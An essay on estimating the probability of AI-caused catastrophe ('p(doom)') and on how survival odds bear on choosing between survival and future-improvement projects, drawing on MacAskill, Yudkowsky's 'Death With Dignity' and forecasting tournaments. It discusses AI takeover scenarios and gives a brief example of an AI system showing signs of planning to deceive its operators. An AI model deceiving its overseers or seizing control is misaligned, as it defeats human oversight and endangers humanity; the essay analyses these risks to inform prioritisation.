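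The low figure is compatible with a high risk of AI takeover because MacAskill thinks an AI that took control from humanity would almost certainly leave the solar system itself. He also claims that humans would survive most takeovers, with a chance of more than half, and perhaps 80%, of still being around after 2100. If the chance of takeover is 30% and humans have an 80% chance of surviving it, takeover adds six percentage points to the risk of human extinction, but next to nothing to the risk that nobody from Earth ever leaves the solar system. MacAskill expects that even if a pandemic killed every human, another technological species would probably evolve while Earth remained habitable.

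He expects people to survive a takeover because keeping them alive would take so few resources. He estimates that all of present civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so a few AI systems with a slight interest in humans would be enough. Those systems might want to honour a promise or run experiments, or they might be nostalgic. Another commenter was less sure, and thought there were compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result of disempowerment. A third asked whether the 1% allowed for mirror life, artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules, against which existing life might have little defence. A disaster that destroyed most complex life would leave much less from which a successor could evolve. The 1% is therefore safest as a claim about AI, since for other disasters it depends on bold assumptions about biology.

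### Why forecasters and specialists disagree

The organisers of the 2022 tournament hoped that debate, teamwork and prize money would lead the experts and the superforecasters to converge on good predictions. The two groups didn't converge, as Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Individual answers also differed much more than the medians did. For extinction caused by AI, the 5th percentile of the participants' answers was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%, even after leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero.

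Selection accounts for some of the gap between the groups, because people who find AI frightening are more likely to make a career of studying it. Suppose a hundred people examine the arguments carefully, and eighty put the risk at 1% while twenty put it at 40%. If all twenty of the worried people then go into AI safety, along with five of the others, the field's median will be 40% and the median of all hundred will be 1%, even if nobody reasoned badly. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* provides a stronger example. Before the event at Harvard, the self-selected audience gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from the AI researchers' survey.

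Specialists reply that they have spent far longer on the problem. One alignment researcher, answering MacAskill's essays, argued that people become more pessimistic the more seriously they study AI risk, and that time spent on a problem predicts success in every field. When asked for evidence, the researcher admitted having no good citation. The claim about pessimism would be hard to test anyway, because people who study the arguments and lose interest tend to leave without publishing an estimate.

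The specialists have a better argument, which is that most short-range questions reward the habit of expecting little to change. If a disaster has a 2% chance of striking each year, there is about a 67% chance that twenty years pass without one. Throughout that time, a forecaster who says 0% every year will score better than one who correctly says 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* offers some support. On the 38 tournament questions with known answers, individual participants did no better than a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

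Superforecasters can answer that every subject has specialists who have devoted their careers to it, yet on those same 38 questions the superforecasters, who are generalists, were almost exactly as accurate as experts working in their own fields. They can also argue that many things have to go wrong before AI causes extinction. In the usual story, AI becomes vastly more capable than people, acquires goals that its makers didn't want, hides them or acts too fast for anyone to respond, and then has some reason to kill everyone. If each of six such steps has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has a 26% chance. If each has a 50% chance, the whole story has less than a 2% chance.

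That calculation is a useful check on anyone who is 95% sure of extinction, but it's easy to misuse. Multiplying the steps as though they were independent gives too low a probability when one underlying fact, such as alignment being very hard, makes several of them likely together. The calculation may also leave out other routes to disaster. And a pessimist can use the same method to make survival look unlikely, by splitting it into steps such as developers noticing the danger, governments agreeing to act, and the technical work succeeding in time.

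Neither side has a good base rate, or frequency of similar past events, to start from. A typical species lasts between one and ten million years, which suggests an extinction risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per century. The superforecasters' 1% is at least a hundred times higher, so they too must think that modern technology has changed the odds. If the right comparison is with the Neanderthals, who disappeared after meeting a more capable relative, the starting risk is much higher than the species average suggests. Choosing between these comparisons already requires a view about what AI will be like.

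Track records are of limited help in judging these estimates, since nobody can have one for predicting human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their beliefs about long-run risk, so the better forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the others.

The results on AI somewhat favour the experts. On four benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given it 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and the experts 8.6%. One participant recalled that the main disagreement about AI risk in the tournament was over whether AI would transform the world this century at all. If so, the superforecasters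 did worst on the issue that kept their risk estimates low, and their 2022 figures for AI are probably too low. This doesn't mean the most pessimistic experts are right, because AI can become powerful quickly without being impossible to control.

Skilled forecasters don't all give low estimates. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Its members were more likely than the tournament's superforecasters to expect AI to transform the world. Some were heavily involved in effective altruism, though, so selection could have affected their figure too.

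### Objections to p(doom)

The term p(doom) began as something of a joke. Tim Tyler, a commenter on LessWrong, was using it by 2010 to tease organisations that raised money by warning of disaster. It became common only after the release of ChatGPT. Some people dislike the term simply because it turns the possible death of everyone into a catchphrase.

A more practical complaint is that people can easily miss how vague the number is. If Ruth tells Tom only that she is worried about AI, he knows he has learned little about what she expects. But when she says her p(doom) is 40%, he may think he knows exactly what she means, although she may have meant takeover while he was thinking of extinction. Many careful people avoid this confusion by stating the event and the deadline, but others tend to leave out the explanation when they repeat the number, as happened to Karnofsky.

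Another complaint is that the probability of doom depends on what people do about it. Christiano thought humans had a 15% chance of building AI systems that take over, given realistic efforts to prevent it, and about 50% if nobody tried. Two people who accept both figures could still report different p(doom)s, depending on whether they count those efforts. Critics also worry that a single forecast encourages fatalism by making the outcome seem beyond anyone's control.

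Defenders of using a single survival estimate argue that no individual can change the odds by more than a tiny fraction of a percentage point, so each person can treat them as fixed. This is reasonable for a private citizen, but less so for a government or a large company, which might change the odds a great deal and would do better to ask for a separate estimate for each course of action.

People who share numbers can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose Ruth changes her estimate to 50% mainly because ten friends have said 50%. If Tom then averages all eleven answers, he counts the friends' reasoning again through Ruth. Similar estimates in a close community may therefore reflect much less independent thought than they seem to.

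The case for keeping the question is that even a badly defined number can quickly reveal large disagreements. The host of *Doom Debates*, which asks it of every guest, concedes that arguing over 30% or 70% would waste everyone's time. But more than a third of the guests answer below 10% or above 90%. When Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark answered above 90% and Ball below 0.1%. The host thought those answers explained most of their disagreement about policy.

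### How much precision the numbers have

Small changes in wording can greatly change people's estimates. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5% when they answered as a percentage and 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, when they answered as "1 in X". Wording also affects experts, even though they are used to small probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes surveys in which AI researchers' median dates for two closely related milestones, human-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labour, were more than 69 years apart.

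Christiano warned that his own answer might be 33% one day and 66% another, and that readers should treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. A move from 33% to 66% is about two bits of log odds. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 1% and its experts put it at 6%, a gap of less than three bits. If other people's estimates are as unsteady as Christiano's, that gap is not much larger than the day-to-day variation in one person's estimate. The gap between Tegmark's and Ball's estimates is at least 13 bits, which is too large for such variation to explain.

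An estimate is usually good to an order of magnitude at best, such as closer to 1% than to 10%, or closer to 10% than to 100%, and only for an event that the speaker has named. When the estimate is very pessimistic, it makes more sense to give the order of magnitude for the chance of survival. Probabilities of doom of 95% and 99.9% look alike, but the first leaves a 1 in 20 chance of survival and the second leaves 1 in 1,000.

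Specifying which event an estimate covers can matter more than making the number more precise. Ruth's 95% and Tom's 5% are estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe. Suppose both expect any such catastrophe to be an AI takeover, and accept MacAskill's more confident guess that humanity would have an 80% chance of surviving one. Then Tom gives humanity a 99% chance of avoiding extinction this century, and Ruth gives it 81%.

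## How survival odds enter the choice of an aim

To choose an aim, Ruth and Tom need to know humanity's survival odds, how much their work could change those odds, and how much it could improve a future humanity would reach anyway. The relevant odds are their 5% and 95% estimates for avoiding existential catastrophe, not just extinction, because a future in which AI keeps humans the way we keep pandas would be almost worthless.

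In the simple model, the future's expected value is *p* × *K*, where *p* is the chance that humanity avoids existential catastrophe and *K* is the future's expected value if it does. A project can raise either number, and survival odds affect how much each kind of project achieves.

### Two parts of a project's value

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi compare each action with a baseline in which the person simply wastes the time or money. An action's impact is the increase in expected value over that baseline, and they split it in two:

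impact = (new *p* − old *p*) × old *K* + new *p* × (new *K* − old *K*).

They call the part before the plus sign the existential impact and the part after it the trajectory impact. Suppose a project raises *p* from 50% to 60% and *K* from 100 units to 110. The expected value of the future rises from 50 units to 66. Of that 16-unit gain, 10 units are existential impact and 6 are trajectory impact. The trajectory impact uses the new *p* because the improvement benefits every future in which humanity survives, including those in which it survives because of the project.

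If projects raise the odds of survival by the same number of percentage points whatever the starting odds, low odds reduce only the trajectory impact. With *K* at 100, one extra point of *p* is worth one unit to both Ruth and Tom. A project that raises *K* to 105 is worth 4.75 units to Tom but only 0.25 to Ruth, because she thinks there is a 95% chance that a catastrophe will wipe out the improvement.

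The two kinds of impact can also conflict. MacAskill and Assadi imagine that new bioweapons give small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. But it would also bring more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, which would permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5%. If bioterrorism is the only danger and *K* is 100, forming the government gains one unit of existential impact and loses five of trajectory impact. Under Maxipok, forming it is still the right choice, because only the probability of an OK outcome counts.

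One reply to *Against Maxipok*, the shorter version of the essay on the EA Forum, was that Maxipok is a heuristic. Bostrom called it a rule of thumb at best, so one counterexample doesn't refute it. Its critics would need to show that some other rule gives good answers more often. That is fair, but the example does show that the rule is unreliable for decisions where a small gain in safety would greatly reduce the quality of the future.

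Ruth's pessimism about AI gives her a reason to make sacrifices to reduce the risk from AI, but it doesn't make small, unrelated dangers more worth removing. A world government that removes a 1% danger can't raise her *p* from 5% to 6%, because other dangers will probably destroy the future anyway. If the dangers are independent, it raises her *p* only to about 5.05%. Because the government also harms *K*, the expected value of the future then falls from 5 units to 4.8, whereas it would rise to 5.7 if *p* reached 6%. The government is then a mistake on any estimate of *p*.

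The split between existential and trajectory impact also depends on what counts as a catastrophe, although the total doesn't. Imagine a project that adds 0.7 units of value by replacing a 1% chance of a permanent dictatorship worth 30 units with a 1% chance of a free future worth 100. All of that gain is existential impact if losing 50% of the future's value is enough for an existential catastrophe, but trajectory impact if the threshold is 90%. In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill instead multiplies the future's average value over time by its duration. Preventing the dictatorship would then count as raising the average value, because a stable dictatorship might last just as long as a free society.

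### Why effort gains most near even odds

Raising the chance of success by one percentage point may be much harder at some starting odds than at others. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) uses a model in which each unit of effort raises the log odds of success by a fixed amount, *a*, whatever the starting odds. If the logarithms are natural and *a* is small, each unit multiplies the odds by about 1 + *a*.

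To find the new probability, multiply the chance of success, *p*, by 1 + *a* and leave the chance of failure at 1 − *p*. The two now add up to 1 + *ap*, so divide both by that total. The new chance of success is *p*(1 + *a*)/(1 + *ap*), and subtracting the old one leaves a gain of *ap*(1 − *p*)/(1 + *ap*). When *a* is small, this is very close to

gain in probability = *a* × *p*(1 − *p*).

*p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at even odds, 0.0475 at 5% or 95%, and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. On this model, the same work adds about five times as much to the chance of survival at even odds as at Ruth's 5% or Tom's 95%. It adds less at Tom's estimate because there is little risk left to remove, and less at Ruth's because solving one problem usually leaves several others that are enough to cause a catastrophe.

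*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote for MIRI in 2017, explains the lower end of the curve. Amber's company is developing trading drones under a chief executive who doesn't understand security. She says that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral, a security expert, answers that the odds against success are more like 1,000,000 to 1, and that tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1. Both round to a 0.0% chance. Reaching Amber's 10% would require improving the original odds by a factor of more than 100,000. If the project had started with a 15% chance, the same fivefold improvement in the odds would have raised it to 47%.

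Coral concludes that people sometimes have to give up on what they can't save. Ruth can't apply that advice by switching from survival to improving the long-run future, because the improvement would also be lost if humanity didn't survive. Very low odds of survival reduce the value of both kinds of work, which favours projects whose benefits don't depend on survival, such as relieving suffering in the next few years.

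### Comparing a survival project with an improvement project

Suppose Ruth and Tom can each fund one of two equally expensive projects. Project S, perhaps research on controlling AI systems, multiplies humanity's odds of survival by 1.1. Project F, perhaps a campaign to keep power widely distributed after AI transforms the economy, raises *K* by 5%. The table shows how much each project increases the expected value of the future, as a fraction of the original *K*.

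| Chance of survival | Gain from S | Gain from F | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | S, by a factor of 2 |
| 5% | 0.0047 | 0.0025 | S, by a factor of 1.9 |
| 50% | 0.024 | 0.025 | F, narrowly |
| 95% | 0.0043 | 0.0475 | F, by a factor of 11 |
| 99.9% | 0.00009 | 0.05 | F, by a factor of 550 |

So Ruth should choose S and Tom should choose F, although they have the same values and agree on what each project does.

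A general rule follows from the formula. Project S adds about *ap*(1 − *p*) × *K* to the expected value of the future. If *g* is the proportional increase in *K*, project F adds *p* × *gK*. Dividing both by *pK* leaves *a*(1 − *p*) for S and *g* for F. Survival work is therefore better when

*a*(1 − *p*) > *g*.

The left side is the proportional increase in *p*, so the rule is to choose the project that raises its factor by the larger percentage. For S, *a* is the natural logarithm of 1.1, about 0.095, and for F, *g* is 0.05. The projects are equally good when humanity has about a 48% chance of survival.

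High survival odds can favour F more strongly than low odds can favour S. As *p* falls towards zero, 1 − *p* approaches one, so S can never be more than about twice as good as F. If Ruth's estimate fell from 5% to one in a million, the comparison would barely change. As *p* approaches 100%, however, 1 − *p* approaches zero and the advantage of F grows without limit. Tom's choice of F is therefore less sensitive than Ruth's choice of S to mistakes about how much the projects achieve. If F raised *K* by 10% instead of 5%, it would be slightly better than S even for Ruth.

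The rule also shows that the starting level matters a great deal when the alternative to a survival project is to improve the future. In the discussion of *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, harsimony, who wrote the post, mistook cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% for equal tenfold improvements. The two cuts are equal in percentage points and in log odds, since each multiplies the odds of survival by 11. But a project to improve the future would have to raise *K* by 10% to do as much good as the first cut, and multiply *K* by ten to match the second.

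Forethought also assigns a probability to flourishing, which it defines as reaching a mostly-great future given survival. It approximates the value of the future as the chance of survival, *p*, multiplied by the chance of flourishing, *q*. If two projects each move the log odds of their own outcome by the same amount, *a*, survival work raises *p* by a proportion *a*(1 − *p*), and flourishing work raises *q* by a proportion *a*(1 − *q*). The better project is therefore the one that targets the less likely outcome. If Ruth and Tom both give flourishing a 20% chance, Ruth should prefer survival work, but only by a factor of 1.2, while Tom should prefer flourishing work by a factor of 16. These figures do not account for uncertainty about how hard flourishing is to achieve, which could make work on it less promising.

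### What the rule assumes

The fixed shift in log odds is a convenient assumption, and nobody has shown that work on existential risk produces one. A project might instead add the same number of percentage points to the chance of survival, whatever that chance was at the start, or it might remove a fixed share of the remaining risk. Forethought notes that many effective altruists define tractability in this last way when they compare causes. By that definition, cutting a risk from 20% to 10% is no harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%, since each halves the risk, although the first cut raises the chance of survival by ten times as many percentage points.

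The next table compares F with three versions of S, each set to gain 2.4 percentage points at even odds. The gains are again fractions of *K*.

| Chance of survival | S multiplies the odds by 1.1 | S adds 2.4 points | S removes 4.8% of the risk | F raises *K* by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0047 | 0.024 | 0.045 | 0.0025 |
| 50% | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 95% | 0.0043 | 0.024 | 0.0024 | 0.0475 |

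Survival work is better at 5% and worse at 95% in every version, so the direction of the rule doesn't depend on the logistic curve. But the size of Ruth's advantage does depend on it, and is a factor of about 2 if effort moves log odds but 18 if effort removes a share of the risk. In a desperate situation, effort could also move the log odds less than usual, perhaps because nobody with power will listen. S might then be worse than F even at 5%.

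The rule also assumes that a future after an existential catastrophe has no value. If such a future would have half the value of *K*, perhaps because AI systems with good lives replace humanity, preventing the catastrophe gains only half as much. S would then be worth slightly less than F even for Ruth. If the future after a catastrophe would be full of suffering and worse than nothing, S would be worth more than it is in the tables.

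Another assumption is that S does not affect *K* and F does not affect *p*. The world government violates this assumption, and ordinary projects might too. For example, a campaign for honest public debate could help people both notice dangers and govern well afterwards, and should then be credited with both effects. The futures that a survival project saves might also be unusually good or bad. Suppose two projects each add one percentage point to *p*, but one saves futures worth 120 units and the other saves futures worth 60 units, under a harsh emergency government. The first does twice as much good. Forethought recommends planning a survival project as if the chance of flourishing were high, since survival is worth most in worlds where that chance is high.

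Finally, both projects have to be possible. If almost every future that avoids catastrophe is about equally good, no project can raise *K* by much, so *g* is close to zero, survival work is the better choice at nearly any odds, and Maxipok is a sound rule after all. Anyone who rejects Maxipok is assuming that surviving futures differ a lot in value and that people today can influence which one happens.

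### Does a precise estimate matter?

*How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, a later question on the EA Forum, identifies Carl Shulman as the prioritisation researcher who disputed harsimony's view that the exact figure hardly matters. Shulman wrote that such estimates affect whether an AI company should hurry, and that they also set budgets across causes and the expected impact a project needs to deserve funding. They also influence how long companies will delay a release for safety testing.

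Budgets can depend on *p* even when the ranking of S and F doesn't. Suppose a funder cares a good deal about the present and has a third option, a health programme worth 0.003 of *K* whether or not humanity survives. At a 5% chance of survival, S is worth 0.0047 of *K*, so it is the better use of the money. At 1%, S is worth about 0.001 of *K*, so the health programme is better, even though the ratio of S's value to F's is almost unchanged.

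Shulman also cited *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022), in which Karnofsky treats the difficulty of alignment as central to strategy. If there were strong arguments that alignment will require heroic coordination, spending a great deal to spread them would be justified. If there were strong arguments that it won't, funders could instead help speed up AI development by the countries and companies most likely to use it wisely. These strategies conflict because the second tries to speed up part of the AI industry, while the first may need that industry to slow down.

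Harsimony answered that a risk above 1% is enough to settle which actions help and which do harm, because it should make companies and governments very cautious. But caution can also create risks. Suppose a company could halve the chance of a catastrophic accident by delaying its new system for a year, but the delay would add three percentage points to the chance that a reckless rival causes a catastrophe first. The delay would reduce the total risk by two points if the accident risk is 10%, but increase it by two points if the accident risk is 2%. Both accident risks are above 1%, but the company should delay only if the accident risk is above 6%.

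If the company thinks 2% and 10% are equally likely, delaying does no good or harm on average. Learning the true figure would let it delay only when that helps, which would add an average of one percentage point to the chance of survival. That is more than twice what project S adds for Ruth. Information is worth much less to a funder choosing between S and F. If the funder thinks Ruth and Tom are equally likely to have the right estimate, F is worth 0.025 of *K* on average and S about 0.0045. Learning who was right would let the funder switch to S if Ruth was, but this would raise the expected gain only to 0.026. F is the safer choice because it achieves much more than S if Tom is right and only slightly less if Ruth is.

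The person who asked the later question wanted Shulman's side to name thresholds. Using invented numbers, they suggested that racing to build advanced AI might be justified if p(doom) is below 2%, a last resort between 2% and 10%, and ruled out above 10%. Shulman had given no such figures. The questioner also pointed out that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, had raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, although his main conclusion, that the risk was disturbingly large, would have been the same at either figure.

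P(doom) alone can't set a threshold, though the complaint is reasonable. The 6% in the example depends on how much a delay reduces accidents and how dangerous the rival is, and a company with a more careful rival should delay at a much lower risk. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky also wanted estimates tied to particular actions, and he suggested asking people instead for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Some commenters found that question unclear too, because a policy might reduce the probability of extinction to 10% or 1% without ruling it out. One of them, who often has to choose between ways to prevent AI takeover, thought the most useful numbers were the probabilities of a bad outcome given both a strategy and the underlying facts about misalignment.

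Harsimony largely accepted the point about how far actions can change the risk, and agreed that it was better to say that "precision beyond order-of-magnitude" doesn't matter. But how precise an estimate needs to be depends on how close the decision is to its break-even point. The company needs more precision than an order of magnitude, because it has to distinguish 4% from 8%. Ruth needs less, since a thousandfold change in her chance of survival would still leave S about twice as good as F.

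The question on the EA Forum also describes a more practical way to deal with the uncertainty. A forum user called Froolow added uncertainty about the inputs to Carlsmith's model of AI risk, which made low-risk worlds look more likely than intuition suggests. Froolow advised funders to prepare separate strategies for high-risk and low-risk worlds, since a plan for the average of the two could suit neither. Froolow also advised them to spend much more on finding out which world they live in.

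### A high chance of doom and a high chance of preventing it

People also use p(doom) to defend AI safety against the charge that it is a Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger demands money and threatens to kill an enormous number of people if refused. The number is so large that paying seems to have the higher expected value, however unlikely the threat is to be real. Most people think paying would be absurd. Some critics see a similar mistake in devoting a career to a tiny chance of saving an enormous future. A common reply is that the probability of doom isn't tiny.

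In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) shows why this reply fails. In the paper's example, God will toss a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land on heaven in return for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell doesn't make the offer any better, because it is still wildly unlikely that the stranger can affect the coin. The relevant probability is the chance that handing over the wallet changes how the coin lands.

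In the simple model, p(doom) is 1 − *p*, and the chance that a project prevents doom is the amount by which it raises *p*. Ruth's p(doom) is 95% and Tom's is 5%, but project S has almost the same chance of preventing doom on either estimate, 0.47% on Ruth's and 0.43% on Tom's. At an even higher p(doom), that chance falls. If humanity had a one in a million chance of survival, S would have only a one in ten million chance of preventing doom. Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* similarly argues that if the odds of survival are so low that people need logarithms to keep track of them, an appeal to how wonderful the future could be begins to resemble the mugger's promise.

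An individual's share is smaller still. Suppose 10,000 people contribute equally to project S. At even odds of survival, each has about a 2.4 in a million chance of making the difference, and at Ruth's or Tom's estimate, roughly one in two million. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that people routinely take precautions, such as buying insurance, against risks of about one in a million, so probabilities like these are not strange enough to ignore. If humanity had only a one in a million chance of survival, each person's share would be one in a hundred billion, which is much harder to defend by comparison with such precautions.

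One commenter on Thornley's post objected that the usual argument is about what society should do, and that a government may have a good chance of reducing the risk. Thornley agreed that a high p(doom) is a reasonable answer in that case, since few people doubt that the world or the US government could avert doom if the danger is real. But he had mostly heard this answer given to individuals wondering whether to work on AI safety. For them, the answer omits the doubtful step from a high chance of doom to a high chance that they personally can prevent it.

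Another commenter argued that small contributions can add up. If each of the 10,000 people refuses to take part because their own chance of making a difference is negligible, together they give up a 2.4-point increase in the chance of survival, which all of them would have thought worthwhile. This is a good reply when the combined effect is large, but it doesn't help when the whole project would add only one in ten million, unless a much bigger effort, such as an international agreement to stop AI development, could change the odds far more.

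Thornley thinks individuals have a high enough chance of making a difference, because the outcome is still open and his readers are at most about four personal connections away from presidents and heads of AI companies. Such connections make influence possible, but they don't show how likely it is or whether it will help. We also have to subtract a person's chance of causing a catastrophe from their chance of preventing one. Someone with a three in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a two in a million chance of causing one adds only one in a million to humanity's chance of survival. If the figures were reversed, that person would do more good by staying out of it.

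## Aiming at survival when it looks very unlikely

Someone who gives humanity a one in a million chance of survival should still prefer project S to project F. But S would raise that chance to only 1.1 in a million, and few people could work for years on something that looks so hopeless. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky proposed a way to cope with this in a LessWrong post usually known as "Death With Dignity".

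### Dignity points

Yudkowsky starts from the claim that humanity won't solve alignment in time. MIRI hasn't solved it, and he thinks nobody else will. He describes how even good safety research might fail. In his example, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI systems finds signs that one of them may be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what they can do, but nobody knows how to build a system that wouldn't deceive them. Since the signs aren't conclusive and rival companies are close behind, the managers carry on. If they stopped, a less careful company would build the same thing perhaps a year later.

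Doubling a tiny chance of survival doubles the expected value of the future, but it can be hard to feel motivated by the change when both chances round to 0%. Yudkowsky therefore suggests measuring contributions in log odds and calling them dignity, so that a project which doubles a tiny chance earns one bit of dignity. In his examples, humanity dies with more dignity if someone warned the managers than if nobody did, and even a failed attempt to produce a warning adds some dignity.

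The early bits matter even though they hardly change the percentage. If humanity's chance is one in a million, ten contributions of one bit each would multiply the odds by 1,024 and bring the chance to about 0.1%. Ten more would bring it to 51%. The second ten would add far more to the percentage, but without the first ten they would only have brought it to about 0.1%. Yudkowsky expects a few projects to contribute only a few bits, further bad news to outweigh them, and everyone to die.

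He still sees a practical use for the points. His picture of AI could be fundamentally wrong in a way that makes the problem easier, and people who had already done the research and spoken honestly about the danger would be best placed to take advantage of that. But he warns readers not to count on this, because such errors usually make things worse, as when engineers misunderstand something fundamental about a rocket and it explodes sooner.

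### The joke and the aim

The post ends with an imaginary reader asking whether it is all an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky answers that of course it is. A colleague at MIRI later published a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another MIRI leader, endorsed. According to the clarification, the only jokes were that answer and the title, which announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. Yudkowsky meant the rest sincerely, although "0%" was a loose way of saying "very low". He had already used the phrase "death with dignity" in a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021.

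The clarification also said that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not expect its staff to adopt Yudkowsky's outlook. When the same colleague surveyed MIRI's researchers a year earlier, the five who replied put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five answers are too few to show what MIRI's staff thought as a whole, but three of the five clearly thought survival had a realistic chance.

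Some readers took the proposal to be a change of aim. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* lists three ways to keep working on something that will probably fail: changing your psychology, which is hard, persuading yourself that success is likely, or changing the goal. On this reading, Yudkowsky changes the goal from ensuring that humanity survives to raising the log odds that it does. The essay argues that this is safer than changing your beliefs, because one false belief leads to others.

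That explains the appeal of dignity points, but log odds would be a bad final goal. Suppose a risky project is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival. The overall chance is then 0.55%, compared with 0.5% for a safe project. Anyone who wants humanity to survive should choose the risky project, but its average log odds are −8.3 bits, compared with −7.6 for the safe one. Someone who cared only about expected dignity would choose the safe project and make extinction slightly more likely. They might even avoid learning how much danger humanity was in, since at low probabilities spreading out the possible estimates lowers the average log odds.

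One reply to this objection compares dignity points to a gambler's rule of staking only part of their money on each bet. A gambler who wants to end up with as much money as possible, and expects many more chances to bet, may still turn down a 51% chance of doubling everything they own, because the other 49% would leave them with nothing to stake later. Similarly, a person can collect bits in the short run because they expect more chances to add to them, while judging the long-run plan by the probability of survival. If the two measures conflict, as they do for the risky and safe projects, the probability should decide, so survival is still the aim and the points only measure progress towards it.

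The measure can help optimists too. Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked measuring the value of work in log odds because people who disagree about the danger could still agree on how much a piece of work helps. He imagined a breakthrough that cut his own estimate of doom from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Each change is worth about one bit, although the first looks far bigger. Another reader compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark, where finding the first digit gains 3.3 bits whether the lock has three dials or ten.

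Ruth and Tom could therefore agree that a project is worth half a bit. They would still have to use their own estimates to decide whether the project was a better use of the money than improving the future.

### Convenient assumptions

Much of Yudkowsky's post warns about a different way of staying motivated. Someone has a clever plan that will work only if an unlikely assumption is true. They decide to act as though it is true, reasoning that if it is false, everyone will die anyway and the plan will have made nothing worse.

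Yudkowsky replies that people rarely stop at one assumption. Suppose a researcher assumes that present methods will be enough to align advanced AI, which has a 20% chance of being true. The researcher then learns that the leading company is careless, and assumes it will become careful in time. When a reckless rival starts to catch up, the researcher assumes the rival will fail. If the second and third assumptions also have a 20% chance each, given the ones before, the chance that all three are true is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The researcher may feel that the plan is going well, even though it depends on all three being true.

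If the plan would raise the chance of survival by 50 percentage points when all three assumptions hold, it adds 0.4 points overall. But if it also lowers the chance of survival by half a point whenever an assumption fails, perhaps by using up people and money that another project needed, the overall loss is almost 0.5 points, which outweighs the gain. The argument that nothing is lost if an assumption is false works only if humanity has no chance of survival in those futures.

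Acting on an unlikely assumption isn't always a mistake. With only the first assumption, the same plan would add 10 points in return for a loss of 0.4. Yudkowsky accepts that an expected-value argument might justify risking everything on an improbable assumption once, but he thinks people who reason this way rarely count how often they have done it.

He also thinks such plans are worse than they look. In a new and dangerous field, he says, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working has essentially none, because most surprises make things harder. Engineers who have tested rockets might agree that most surprises are bad. But his rule for judging plans is very hard to check, and someone who applies it to every proposal will never find one that gives them more hope.

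Applied too strictly, the warning would rule out useful work, since almost any contribution to survival depends on other things going right. Ladish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, distinguishes comfortable improbabilities from things that have to work for humanity to avoid extinction. He thinks people can legitimately work on one of these necessary things while doubting that the others will work.

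Ruth expects humanity to survive in 50 of 1,000 possible futures. Suppose present alignment methods turn out to be enough in 10 of those 50. Someone who assumes they will be enough has stopped preparing for the other 40. Now suppose that in all 50, somebody finds a reliable way to tell whether an AI system is deceiving its operators. Someone who works on that is preparing for all 50.

Such work can be valuable even at long odds. If survival needs three things to go right and each has a 20% chance, humanity has a 0.8% chance. Raising one of the three to 30% raises the total to 1.2%, a gain of more than half a bit. The researcher with three convenient assumptions was relying on the same 0.8% chance. But someone working on one part knows that the other two will probably fail, and has reason to help with them or to change plans if one becomes impossible. It can be hard to tell whether a part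 really is necessary, and people are likely to overrate the need for their own speciality.

### Playing to outs

Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but found the name depressing, because "dying with dignity" made him think of terminally ill patients who have accepted death. He preferred "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player's outs are the cards that would still let them win. A player who is about to lose might have only two outs among the 40 cards left in the deck. The best move is then often one that wins if they draw either card next, even though it loses the other 95% of the time, because playing more cautiously might only delay defeat.

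A card player knows what is in the deck, but several commenters objected that nobody knows humanity's outs, and that an apparent out may not be real or may be a small share of the total. AI turning out to be less dangerous than Ruth expects is also an out, and she could lose it by gambling everything on a desperate plan. One commenter concluded that ordinary sensible play is usually better unless you are extremely sure you know all your outs.

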